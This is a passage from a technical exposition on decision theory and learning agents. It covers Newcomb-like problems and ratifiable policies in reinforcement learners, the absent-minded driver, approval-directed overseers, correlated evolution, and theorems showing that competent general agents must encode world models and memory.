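The ability to learn preferences also weakens the argument about mimicry, because a player who infers preferences from past choices does not have to rely on outward signs. The impostor in the duopoly profits by producing 3/10 where a manager with a real taste for size would produce 2/5, so anyone who sees the quantity can tell them apart. To stay disguised, the impostor would also have to produce 2/5, and would then gain nothing from the disguise.

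## Learning when the environment responds to the agent's policy

In a game, a visible taste or belief can benefit an agent because other players adjust to it. This can also happen without other players if the environment reacts to the agent's dispositions as well as its actions. Whether a learning process then finds the best policy depends on what the process assigns values to.

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It can take either the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, and left the box empty otherwise.

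*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes the two main answers to Newcomb's problem. *Evidential decision theory* rates an act by what the agent should expect given that it performs the act. One-boxers can expect $1,000,000 and two-boxers $1,000, so the theory recommends one-boxing. *Causal decision theory* counts only what the act causes. Taking both boxes cannot change their contents and always adds $1,000, so this theory recommends two-boxing.

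### Scoring policies and scoring actions

Suppose the predictor can read the agent's policy, its probability *p* of one-boxing, but cannot foresee the random draw that determines the action. The predictor fills the opaque box with probability *p*. One-boxing then pays 1,000,000*p* on average, and two-boxing pays 1,000,000*p* + 1,000.

| Probability of one-boxing | Average from one-boxing | Average from two-boxing | Average of the whole policy |
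|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.9 | 900,000 | 901,000 | 900,100 |
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 501,000 | 500,500 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 101,000 | 100,900 |
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A selector that compares whole policies uses the last column and picks the agent that always one-boxes. A selector that adjusts the values of single actions compares the two columns before the last. Two-boxing is better by 1,000 at every *p*, so this selector lowers *p*. Lowering *p* reduces both averages but not the gap between them, so the process ends at two-boxing with a score of 1,000.

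Calculus shows what the second selector misses. Write *q*₁(*p*) and *q*₂(*p*) for the averages from one-boxing and two-boxing. The policy's score is *p* *q*₁ + (1 − *p*) *q*₂, and its slope is

[*q*₁ − *q*₂] + [*p* *q*₁′ + (1 − *p*) *q*₂′] = −1,000 + 1,000,000.

The first bracket is the effect of choosing one action more often while the chance of a full box stays fixed. The second is the policy's effect on that chance. A selector that adjusts single actions responds only to the first bracket, which here has the wrong sign.

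The outcome also depends on what the predictor predicts, so the same learner can one-box with one predictor and two-box with another. If the predictor foresees the act itself, the learner receives 1,000,000 whenever it one-boxes and 1,000 whenever it two-boxes, and it learns to one-box. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* that this version is an ordinary Markov decision process. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, Mayer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) tested unmodified reinforcement learners on a version of Newcomb's problem and found that they learned the action with the highest expected utility.

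### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues study what they call a *Newcomblike decision process*, a Markov decision process in which the rewards and the chances of moving between states may also depend on the agent's policy. Their practical example is a self-driving car. If the car drives carefully on some days of a trial and aggressively on others, and other drivers can't tell which day it is, careful driving may get better results. But once drivers know that this type of car is always careful, they may cut in front of it more often, and careful driving then takes more time than the trial suggested.

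The paper considers value-based learners, such as Q-learning, that mostly choose the action with the highest estimated value. An *ε-greedy* learner chooses that action most of the time but tries another a small fraction ε of the time. A *softmax* learner gives every action some probability, with more for higher estimates, and a "temperature" controls how strongly it favours the best. Both usually explore less over time.

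A policy is *strongly ratifiable* if every action it ever takes has the highest expected reward of any available action, given that the agent is following that policy. The term comes from a doctrine in decision theory that, roughly, a decision is rational only if the chosen act still has the highest expected utility once the agent has made the decision. Always two-boxing is the only strongly ratifiable policy here. Always one-boxing isn't, because an agent with that policy would average 1,001,000 by taking both boxes.

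The main theorem assumes that the learner almost always takes its highest-rated action in the long run, and that its estimates become accurate for any policy it settles on. Under these assumptions, if the learner's policy converges, the limit must be strongly ratifiable in every state the learner visits infinitely often. If the learner settled on a policy that sometimes took an inferior action, it would eventually rate that action lower and move away from the policy. Q-learning meets the accuracy condition if it tries every action in every state infinitely often, has suitable learning rates and works in an environment that changes continuously with the policy. The same continuity guarantees that at least one strongly ratifiable policy exists.

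If a learner stops exploring, the policy it ends with need only be *weakly ratifiable*, meaning that all the actions it actually takes are equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action in a given state meets this condition. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that one-boxes from the start and never tries anything else collects $1,000,000 every time. If it experimented, it would discover the extra $1,000 from taking both boxes and eventually lose the million.

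Linsefors mentioned the result in a comment on *Selection Theorems*, and Wentworth replied that it was "definitely a selection theorem". It is unusual because ratifiability need not help an agent score well. In another example by Bell and colleagues, both actions' rewards are reduced by 100(*p* − ½)², where *p* is the probability of the first action, and the first action's reward is 1 higher than the second's. The best policy takes the first action 50.5% of the time and averages about 0.5. The only strongly ratifiable policy always takes the first action and averages −24.

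The theorem also doesn't determine which ratifiable policy a learner will reach. Suppose an agent plays against an opponent who uses the same policy. Each earns 2 if they both choose *a*, 1 if they both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing *a*, always choosing *b*, and choosing *a* one time in three are all ratifiable, but they earn an average of 2, 1 and 2/3, respectively.

### When learning does not settle

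In the Death in Damascus problem, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has already chosen a city by reading the man's policy and copying its probabilities. The man earns 10 if he avoids Death and 0 otherwise. If he stays with probability *p*, he survives with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). His best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is therefore to toss a fair coin, which gives him an even chance of surviving.

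An ε-greedy learner cannot converge to that policy, because it always strongly favours one city. Death is usually in the city the learner currently favours, so the other city looks better. Even if the learner spent half its days in each city, it would do badly, because Death responds to its current policy. With ε at 1%, it survives about 2% of the time.

A softmax learner can mix actions, and in simulations of a version in which meeting Death in Aleppo still earns 5, Bell and colleagues found that it reliably reached the best policy, fleeing with probability 2/3, provided that the temperature fell slowly enough. But they also constructed a three-action problem in which the only ratifiable policy is to mix the actions equally, and the rewards tend to push the learner away whenever it comes near that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax learner almost surely never converges in this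 problem.

A simpler case is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays each move with the same probability as the learner, where a win earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. If the learner mostly plays rock, so does the opponent, so the learner switches to paper and then, for the same reason, to scissors. In the experiments, the learners cycled through the moves this way, and each phase was longer than the last. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither type of learner converges.

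Converging would not help the agent in this game, because the only ratifiable policy is to play all three moves equally often, which is the worst policy and averages −3. Always playing the same move always draws and averages 0. An ε-greedy learner that experiments 1% of the time averages about −0.09 whichever move it currently favours, so it comes close to the best score by failing to converge.

One remedy is to estimate the value of policies instead of actions. Bell and colleagues report that in earlier work, learners that did this converged to the best of the policies they considered. They suggest training a function to predict a policy's score, but say it is an open question whether this is practical. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an agent for small Newcomb-like problems that judges plans by their lowest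 expected reward across the possibilities it allows for. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) argue that to do well on average across many environments that simulate it, an agent must take its own hypothetical behaviour into account.

### The absent-minded driver

Policies and outcomes can also be linked without a predictor. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) review the debate over an example they had introduced. A driver needs to leave the highway at the second of two identical intersections, but cannot remember whether he has passed the first. Leaving at the first earns 0, leaving at the second earns 4, and driving past both earns 1.

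He cannot plan to continue once and then exit, because the intersections look the same to him. His plan is therefore a single probability *p* of continuing, with the value

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

The slope, 4 − 6*p*, is zero at *p* = 2/3, where the plan is worth 4/3. If he could not randomise, his best plan would be to always continue, which is worth 1.

Now suppose he is following this plan and arrives at an intersection. He always reaches the first one and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so he gives himself a 3/5 chance of being at the first. If he could choose a new *p* for this intersection and any later one, its expected value would be

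(3/5)(4*p* − 3*p*²) + (2/5)(4 − 3*p*).

This is highest at *p* = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 for the original plan. He would therefore want to change his mind, although he has learned nothing unexpected. This reasoning would lead him to revise every probability except 4/9, which is worth only about 1.19 as a plan.

Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), deny that there is a paradox. In their view, the driver controls only what he does at the present intersection and must take his behaviour at the other one as given. Exiting now is worth (2/5) × 4 = 1.6. Continuing now is worth 2 if he is at the first intersection and 1 if he is at the second, so its expected value is (3/5) × 2 + (2/5) × 1 = 1.6. Since the two values are equal, he has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein object, asking what "mysterious psychic process" would make him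 treat a change of mind as a single event when he will soon face an identical intersection.

In a learning agent, the answer to this question depends on the training procedure. If the procedure credits every choice with the final payoff of the trip, then at any *p* the average payoff for continuing minus the average for exiting is (4 − 6*p*)/(1 + *p*). This has the same sign as the slope of the plan's value, so a learner that adjusts single actions and can randomize between them moves towards the best plan. In Newcomb's problem, such a learner moves away from the best plan. The results differ because the driver's policy affects the payoff only through his own choices, all of which are in his records, whereas the predictor's response to a policy is not recorded as a consequence of any single choice.

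Even without a predictor, a learner may end up with an inferior plan. If the payoffs are changed to 1 for leaving at the first intersection, 0 for leaving at the second and 2 for driving past both, a driver who always exits gets 1. If he continued just once, he would exit at the second intersection and get 0. No single change helps him, although always continuing would earn 2. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) uses the term *CDT equilibrium*, after causal decision theory, for a plan that no single change can improve, and proves that every such problem has one. Finding the best plan is much harder. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) shows that even deciding approximately whether some plan reaches a given value is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast for all large problems. The paper treats CDT equilibria as a more suitable target for optimisation algorithms.

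Cooper and colleagues use the driver's reasoning to reconcile causal decision theory with one-boxing. The agent in Newcomb's problem might suspect that it is a simulation the predictor is running to make its prediction. If it is, one-boxing causes the predictor to fill the box. If the agent thinks it has an even chance of being the simulation, the expected payoff from one-boxing is higher by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, so causal decision theory recommends one-boxing without any change to its choice rule. Cooper and colleagues prove that suitable beliefs make the best plan acceptable to a causal agent whenever the environment's response is a smooth function of the policy. If the response can jump, in some problems no reasonable theory of such beliefs always succeeds.

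### An overseer with its own decision theory

The learners so far received a reward that depended on what actually happened. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, considers an agent whose score comes from an overseer, who estimates how much good its act has done. The overseer has a utility function *U* and some observation *o* of the world. After the agent takes act *a*, she can compute the score in two ways:

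*r* = E[*U* | *a*, *o*] or *r* = E[*U* | do(*a*), *o*].

The first is the ordinary expectation given the act, as in evidential decision theory. In the second, do(*a*) means that something outside the situation sets the act, so the act carries no information about its own causes, as in causal decision theory. The agent chooses the act with the highest expected score, and it can also compute that expectation in either way, so the whole system contains two decision theories.

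Consider Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 90% of the time. If the overseer scores the agent after counting its money, her causal and evidential formulas give the same score, because the agent's act adds nothing to what she already knows. The agent still has to work out how its act bears on the money, so its choice depends on its own decision theory. A causal agent takes both boxes, and an evidential agent takes only the opaque one.

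Suppose instead that the overseer never sees the money and scores only the act. If she uses the ordinary expectation, one-boxing scores 900,000 and two-boxing scores 101,000. The act now causes the score, so even a causal agent one-boxes. If she uses the causal expectation, two-boxing always scores 1,000 more, so even an evidential agent takes both boxes. The table shows the two cases in which the overseer and the agent disagree.

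| Overseer | Agent | Choice if the overseer sees the money | Choice if she sees only the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Causal | Both boxes | Opaque box only |
| Causal | Evidential | Opaque box only | Both boxes |

A designer who wants the overseer's theory to prevail should therefore have the overseer score each act before learning its result. This makes the scores less accurate and may slow learning. If the overseer uses both the act and its result, the designer has to give the agent and the overseer the same theory.

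A causal overseer who sees only the act agrees that a two-boxer has probably received very little, so the ordinary expectation is her honest estimate of the money. But if she reports it, she teaches the agent to one-box, which she considers a mistake. To teach two-boxing, she has to give scores that she knows are poor estimates.

The analysis covers single decisions by agents that already have a model of the world. Oesterheld leaves open which theory, if any, describes actual reinforcement learning algorithms. Bell and colleagues partly answer this question for value-based learners, whose behaviour does not simply follow one theory or the other, because it depends on whether the predictor reads the policy or foresees the act.

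### Correlated pairing in evolution

Natural selection also compares types by results, whatever produced them. Skyrms, in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994), connects this with decision theory. If animals meet at random, each type faces the same mixture of partners, and its fitness is an average weighted by the types' shares of the population. If like tends to meet like, the weights have to be conditional on the animal's own type:

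fitness of *B* = Σ_A pr(*A* | *B*) × (payoff to *B* when it meets *A*).

Evidential decision theory has the same form, with acts in place of types. Skyrms argues that the right framework for correlated evolution is the one in Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, the classic statement of evidential decision theory.

Suppose animals play a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation earns each of them 3 and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector earns 5 and a lone cooperator 0. If half the population cooperates and meetings are random, cooperators average 1.5 and defectors 3. If each animal instead meets its own type 60% of the time and a random member of the population otherwise, cooperators average 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 2.4, and defectors 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8. With these numbers, cooperators have the advantage whatever their share of the population, so they take over.

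Selection can favor cooperation when cooperators tend to meet other cooperators, which may happen because relatives live close together. One animal's cooperation doesn't cause its partner to cooperate, and any single animal would gain by defecting if its partner stayed the same. But selection acts on how a type does on average, and a type that defects meets other defectors more often. Cooperation keeps its advantage only if cooperators continue to meet each other more often as the population changes. If the animals started to mix freely, defectors would win.

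### Whether a rewarded act is rational

Causal decision theorists can accept these calculations and still recommend two-boxing. They agree that two-boxers should expect only $1,000. But in their view, one-boxers are richer because the predictor favours agents it expects to one-box, and the two groups faced different choices. An agent facing a full box would get $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 by taking both boxes, and an agent facing an empty one would get $1,000 instead of nothing. If a predictor rewards irrational agents, they will prosper, and a selector that scores by wealth will retain them. Their success is then evidence about what the predictor rewards, and does not show that one-boxing is rational.

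This reply is consistent, and it applies equally to results that seem to favour causal decision theory. A value-based learner ends up two-boxing because of how it assigns credit, and this training outcome is not an argument that two-boxing is rational. Bell and colleagues note that philosophers still disagree about whether a rational decision must be ratifiable.

The dispute matters less for what a selector should produce. A causal decision theorist who builds an agent before the predictor examines it can cause the box to be full by building a one-boxer, so she should build one. The two theories then agree about which agent to build, though they still disagree about how many boxes it should take. They agree only if the design is chosen before the predictor gets its evidence. Cooper and colleagues observe that if the predictor relied on a person's DNA at birth, a causal decision theorist would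 see no benefit in any commitment the person made later.

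## What competence forces an agent to model and remember

An agent with a single task can do it well despite false beliefs. The umbrella app that assumed a 50% chance of rain gave perfect advice because its error about the stakes cancelled its error about the chance of rain. Such errors are unlikely to cancel on every task if the tasks vary enough. Since 2024, several researchers have turned this intuition into theorems about what an agent must know and remember to do well on many tasks.

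### The regulator theorems

These results descend from the *good regulator theorem*, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970 as "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator responds to the state of a system to keep some outcome steady. Conant and Ashby measured steadiness by entropy, which is zero if the outcome is always the same. People often cite the theorem as proof that a good controller must contain a model of whatever it controls.

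Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that the theorem itself is much weaker. It establishes only that some optimal regulator always responds to the same state in the same way. The "model" is this mapping from states to responses, and it may give the same response to every state. For example, if shutting a valve stops the flow through a pipe at any pressure, a regulator can keep the flow perfectly steady by always keeping the valve shut. Its "model" of the pressure is then a single instruction that contains no information about the pressure.

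Wentworth proposed a repaired version, the "gooder regulator theorem", that adds two conditions. The regulator has to compress its observations into a summary before it learns which of many games it will play, and selection favours the smallest summary that still allows the best play. If the games are varied enough, this summary corresponds one-to-one to the Bayesian probabilities of the system's states given the observations.

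For example, suppose the chance of rain is 60% when the morning sky is black, 30% when it is grey and 10% when it is clear. At stakes of 10 and 2, the umbrella is worth taking whenever the chance of rain exceeds 1/6, so the app needs to store only whether the sky was clear. But if the stakes could be anything and the commuter announces them after the app has deleted its picture, the app must also store whether the sky was black or grey. It still has no reason to distinguish two shades of grey with the same chance of rain.

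The theorem assumes that the regulator has a separate part that stores the summary. It justifies calling that part a model of the system, but does not show that a selected agent will have such a part.

### Adapting to change requires causal knowledge

Richens and Everitt study agents that must cope with changes in their environment. They describe the environment with a *causal Bayesian network*, a diagram of which variables affect which others, plus the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. A change is an intervention that sets or transforms a variable, or a random mixture of such interventions. The agent knows what has changed but can't practice in the new conditions.

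An agent needs more than correlations for this. Suppose somebody fits a blue filter to the umbrella app's camera, so that every sky looks clear. An app that models only how often clear images and rain occur together still gives rain a probability of 0.11, so it never advises taking the umbrella and scores 0. An app that represents the filter as changing the image but not the weather ignores the image and returns to 0.2, so it advises taking the umbrella every day and scores 0.4.

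Richens and Everitt's first theorem assumes that the agent chooses optimally, for a known utility function, under every mixture of interventions. In almost all environments, an observer can then use the agent's choices to reconstruct the causal diagram and its probabilities for every variable that influences utility, including variables the agent never observes.

The proof finds the mixtures at which the best action changes. Suppose the app has no data on the sky, but is given the probability *q* that a machine will prevent rain. Otherwise the machine leaves the weather alone. The chance of rain is then 0.2 × (1 − *q*). The umbrella is worth taking only if this exceeds 1/6, so the app stops advising it once *q* reaches 1/6. An observer who knows the stakes can calculate the app's prior of 0.2 from the value of *q* at which the advice changes.

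"Almost all" excludes finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of an outcome but not its average. An agent that maximises expected utility has no use for such a variable. If the agent falls slightly short of the optimum, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the observer may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies under all these changes, for any utility function that depends on the modelled variables.

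The conclusion is strong because it assumes that the agent can cope with changes to every variable in its environment. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. To make good decisions at once, she must know how the treatment affects their diseases and symptoms. But no doctor copes with every conceivable change, and they expect that a smaller set of changes would require only a less complete model. Their proofs are also limited to decisions that do not affect the environment, such as predicting the weather.

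### Either-or goals

An agent may instead face many goals in an environment that stays the same. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) considers an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several such sequences. The agent must reach each sub-goal now, in the next step or eventually. A maintenance robot's goal, for example, might be to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

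Under these assumptions, an observer can work out the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose that pushing a sticky door opens it 30% of the time. The observer gives a robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways: press a green button and then have the door open at most *r* times in its next ten pushes, or press a red button and then have the door open more than *r* times. The robot can always return to the door, so it will eventually complete the ten pushes. It cannot influence how many of them succeed, so it can only improve its chances by first pressing the button for the likelier outcome.

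Red succeeds with probability 0.62 when *r* is 2, and green succeeds with probability 0.65 when *r* is 3. The best robot therefore presses red for every *r* up to 2 and green from 3 onwards. It switches at the median number of openings, 3 in 10, so the observer can get an estimate of 30% from the robot's presses without watching the door or being told a probability.

For an agent that doesn't randomise, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in an estimated probability *P* is at most

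√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For the door, with δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.07 at a depth of 100 and 0.007 at a depth of 10,000. Even if the robot's chance of success is only a tenth of the best possible (δ = 0.9), the bound at a depth of 10,000 is 0.02. The bound is less informative for rare events. If the true probability is 0.001, the bound at a depth of 100 with δ = 0.1 is nearly 0.005, so the agent's estimate may be several times the true value.

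Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, with longer records for some agents than others. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's premise and makes its bound uninformative. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a small average error, which fell as the agents became competent at deeper goals, at about the rate in the theorem. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the method to work.

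### From worst-case to average performance

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a version for average performance that also covers agents that randomise. His first step treats each either-or goal as a bet. Suppose one option succeeds with probability ½ + *m* and the other with probability ½ − *m*, and let *w* be the probability that the agent picks the worse one. Its chance of success is then ½ + *m* − 2*mw*. The normalised regret is the fraction by which this falls short of the best chance, ½ + *m*:

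regret = *w* × 4*m* / (1 + 2*m*).

For a bet at 75% against 25%, *m* is 0.25 and the multiplier is 2/3, so an agent with a regret of 0.01 picks the worse option only 1.5% of the time. At 51% against 49%, the same regret allows it to pick the worse option about a quarter of the time. Low regret therefore guarantees mostly correct choices only when one option is clearly better than the other.

The second step applies this to every threshold. An optimal robot bets on "more than *k* openings" for each *k* below the median, so the number of such bets equals the median. If the robot randomises, the observer adds up its probabilities of betting on "more". The estimate is this sum minus one half, divided by the number of pushes *n*. For the door, the sum is 3 and there are ten pushes, so the estimate is (3 − ½)/10 = 0.25.

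The estimate can be wrong because the robot bets wrongly near the median, where the odds are close to even, or because it bets wrongly elsewhere. The number of thresholds near the median grows only with the square root of *n*, so their share shrinks as *n* grows, and regret limits the wrong bets elsewhere. Let γ be the margin above which a bet counts as clear, and let δ̄ be the average regret over all transitions and thresholds. Nayebi's first theorem bounds the average error by

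*t* / √*n* + δ̄ / *c* + a term of order 1/*n*,

where *t* = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) and *c* = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). With γ = 0.25 and an average regret of 0.01, *t* is 1.73 and *c* is 2/3. The first two terms add up to about 0.19 for 100 pushes (0.173 + 0.015) and 0.03 for 10,000 (0.017 + 0.015). The constants in Nayebi's proof put the remaining term at up to about 0.035 for 100 pushes, and it is negligible for 10,000.

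The second term does not shrink as *n* grows, so this theorem never guarantees an average error below the average regret. It also guarantees nothing about any particular transition, since an agent can be completely wrong about a few and still do well on average. But a low average regret is hard to achieve. With 100 pushes there are 101 thresholds, and a robot that believes the door opens half the time bets wrongly at 20 of them (30 to 49), which gives it an average regret of about 0.17 on this door.

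### Which goals force a model

An agent needs to model very little to achieve goals that depend only on the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for all such goals without its choices revealing anything about the size of any transition probability. If the robot wants the door open now and can either push or pull, it needs to know only which is more likely to work. A robot that rightly prefers pushing behaves the same way whether pushing works 90% of the time or 3%. Nayebi's bound is also uninformative for a single attempt. The robot's choice on an either-or goal about one push shows only whether the door opens more than half the time.

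Repetition matters because it makes the best choice depend on a count, which in turn depends on the probability. In the proofs, however, each goal involves repeating one action many times and counting its outcomes, which few real tasks require. The number of goals up to depth *n* grows doubly exponentially with *n*, and the proofs use only a small part of them. Even so, for the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Nayebi's family for 100 attempts contains 20 × 5 × 20 × 101 = 202,000 goals.

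*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) reduces the requirement considerably. It uses goals with only two alternatives, such as the door opening on the first push or failing to open *s* times in a row. In the door example, the door opens on the first push with probability 0.3, fails three times in a row with probability 0.343, and fails four times in a row with probability 0.240. The best robot therefore bets on three failures over one opening, but on one opening over four failures. From these two choices alone, an observer can infer that the door opens between 27.6% and 31.8% of the time. With longer runs, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*, which is faster than in Richens and colleagues' theorem.

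Cifuentes also extends that theorem to agents that randomise, if δ is below one half. The proof needs this limit because an agent that tosses a coin for every either-or goal has at least half the best possible chance of success, yet we can learn nothing from its choices.

Richens and colleagues suggest that many other sets of simple tasks would also force an agent to model its environment. Nobody has shown that these include the tasks on which people train or select agents. The goals in the proofs also have no deadline. Cifuentes notes that his result for partly hidden environments might not hold if agents were rewarded for speed as well as success, because the optimal agents in his proof wander at random until they reach the right place.

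### Causes and counterfactuals

The models that these theorems recover give the probability of each next state under each action, which is causal information if choosing an action amounts to intervening on the environment. They do not give the causal relations between variables within one state. Suppose a room's state consists of its temperature and humidity. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can plan optimally for every goal without knowing which of the two affects the other. An agent that must adapt when someone else changes the humidity does need to know this, so adapting to new environments takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals.

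Even optimal behaviour does not determine an agent's beliefs about counterfactuals, or what would have happened if it had acted differently. Nayebi proves this with a simple example. Suppose a machine has a lamp and two buttons, and tosses a hidden coin each time the agent presses one. In one design, the lamp lights on heads whichever button the agent presses. In the other, the left button lights the lamp on heads and the right button lights it on tails. In both designs, each button lights the lamp half the time. But if the agent presses left and the lamp lights, the right button would also have lit it in the first design and would not have in the second. Since the agent can press only one button per toss, this difference never affects whether it achieves a goal about actual events, so selecting agents by such goals does not determine their counterfactual beliefs.

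### Partly hidden environments

An agent that cannot see the whole state has to rely on its history. For this case, Nayebi replaces transitions with *tests*. A test combines a planned series of actions with an event that may occur among the resulting observations, and the agent bets on whether it will. As before, low average regret means the agent rarely bets wrongly on tests with clear odds.

But such bets show only which result is more likely. An agent makes the same bet whether an event has a 60% or a 90% chance. Nayebi constructs two environments that have different probabilities but the same best bet on every possible test. To recover the probabilities, he lets the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the agent prefers the event to a 55% lottery but not to a 65% one, it must put the event's chance between 55% and 65%. With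 ten evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most 0.0225, so the typical error is at most 0.15.

His theorem on memory follows from the same arithmetic. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but an event has a 75% chance after one and a 25% chance after the other. An agent whose memory is the same in both cases must bet the same way, so any bet that improves its result after one history worsens it equally after the other. Its average regret is 1/3, however it bets. An agent with lower average regret must remember something that distinguishes the histories.

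The theorem does not specify where the memory has to be. The bird that searched for hidden worms got some of its memory from the novelty bonus in its reward function.

Nayebi derives several other results from this theorem. If the correct bet on a test reverses between two regimes, such as plenty and scarcity, a competent agent has to keep track of the regime. He compares such lasting internal variables to emotions, but makes no claim about experience. If the tests fall into separate blocks, the agent's memory must keep the distinctions that each block requires. He calls this "informational modularity", although the proof does not show that the agent stores them in separate modules. Finally, if two agents do well on the same tests and remember only what those tests require, their memories match up to a relabelling. Selection for performance alone does not rule out extra memory.

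### Agents that must find out which environment they are in

Richens and Everitt's agents know what has changed, and in Nayebi's bets the agent knows which test it faces. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that knows its goal but has to work out from experience which of several environments it is in. The paper proves that if two environments require different actions at the same observed state, and any near-optimal agent is likely to pass through that state, then a near-optimal agent's memory at that state must differ between the two environments.

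The theorem puts a lower limit on the difference. Suppose the agent always reaches a fork, a wrong turn lowers its score by 0.5 points, and its total score is within 0.05 of the best possible in both environments. Ignoring discounting, it takes a wrong turn at most 0.05/0.5, or 10%, of the time in each environment. Its two distributions of memory states must then be at least 0.8 apart, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

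Yamin and colleagues tested the idea in a small maze called ForkWorld. A corridor leads to a fork, and the goal is at the end of the upper or lower arm. In half of the episodes, the actions "up" and "down" are swapped. The agent knows which arm to reach but not whether the actions are swapped. The researchers trained each type of agent eight times, then tried to determine from its internal state at the fork whether the actions were swapped. They also trained a separate network to predict the next position from that internal state and the agent's action. The last column compares this network's errors with those of a baseline that always predicts the most common result.

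| Agent | Success rate | Correct reading on return to the fork | Prediction errors (baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.28) |
| Record of the last few steps | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.33 (0.47) |
| Recurrent memory of states | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.17 (0.46) |
| Recurrent memory of states and actions | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.28 (0.48) |

On the first visit to the fork, no agent's internal state indicated better than chance whether the actions were swapped, because nothing in the corridor shows this. So none of the agents could meet the theorem's standard on that visit, since the theorem compares them with an agent that already knows whether the actions are swapped. The agents with memory distinguished the two environments only after trying an arm and coming back. The experiment therefore illustrates the argument more than it tests the theorem.

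The success rates also depend on how the agents were trained. An agent without memory could have succeeded half the time by always choosing the same action at the fork. The trained agents without memory did worse because contradictory feedback kept them from settling on any action. A recurrent network that was told whether the actions were swapped succeeded only 78% of the time, while a simpler network with the same information always succeeded. Some of the recurrent agents' failures were therefore probably due to difficulties in training rather than a lack of information.

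A second theorem gives conditions under which an observer can decode the environment's local transition probabilities from the agent's memory. It assumes that the memory contains enough information to estimate the value of many small bets on the next state. This assumption nearly contains the conclusion, since the values of enough such bets determine the transition probabilities. In the experiment, success was only loosely related to decodability. The agent with a record of its last few steps succeeded most often, but using its internal state reduced the prediction errors by only 30%, compared with 63% for the recurrent agent that remembered states.

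Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extend Richens and Everitt's theorem to agents whose decisions affect the environment, but still assume that those agents know what has changed.

### Extracted models and internal models

Richens and colleagues conclude that general agents "contain" world models, in the sense that a fixed procedure can compute the model from the agent's policy. The procedure works for every environment of the permitted kind and contains no information about any particular one, so the information about the sticky door must come from the robot.

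This does not settle how the agent stores the information or whether it uses it to plan. A robot could hold a table with the correct button for each either-or goal, and the observer could still recover the 30% from it, even though the table does not contain that number. Similarly, the umbrella app had only two lines of advice, and neither contained the prior. Richens and colleagues claim that the policy encodes a model, but explicitly do not claim that the agent plans with it.

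When a new kind of goal arises, an agent with an explicit model can plan for it, but an agent with a table has no entry to consult. Richens and colleagues argue that an agent competent at simple tasks has enough knowledge to generalise "(in principle)" to any task. The qualification matters for the agent with a table, because somebody would first have to extract the model from the table and then plan with it.

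The best reason to expect an explicit model is that it can take less storage than a table. In the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a full model needs at most 2,000 numbers, while a table for Nayebi's goals needs 202,000 entries. Robson's argument for storing utilities has the same form. But the world-model theorems don't include a penalty for storage, so we have to assume separately that the selector applies one. Only the gooder regulator theorem includes this assumption.

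Cifuentes's version of the theorem for partly hidden environments holds even if all states look identical to the agent. In that case, the optimal agent chooses the correct first action and then moves at random until it has fulfilled the goal, perhaps without ever noticing that it has. It still has to know the relevant probability to make its first choice, because the goals refer to the true states. It wouldn't need this knowledge if the goals referred only to what it can observe. An observer who recovers a complete map of the hidden states therefore learns what the agent must know to choose its first action, but very little about how it moves through the environment.

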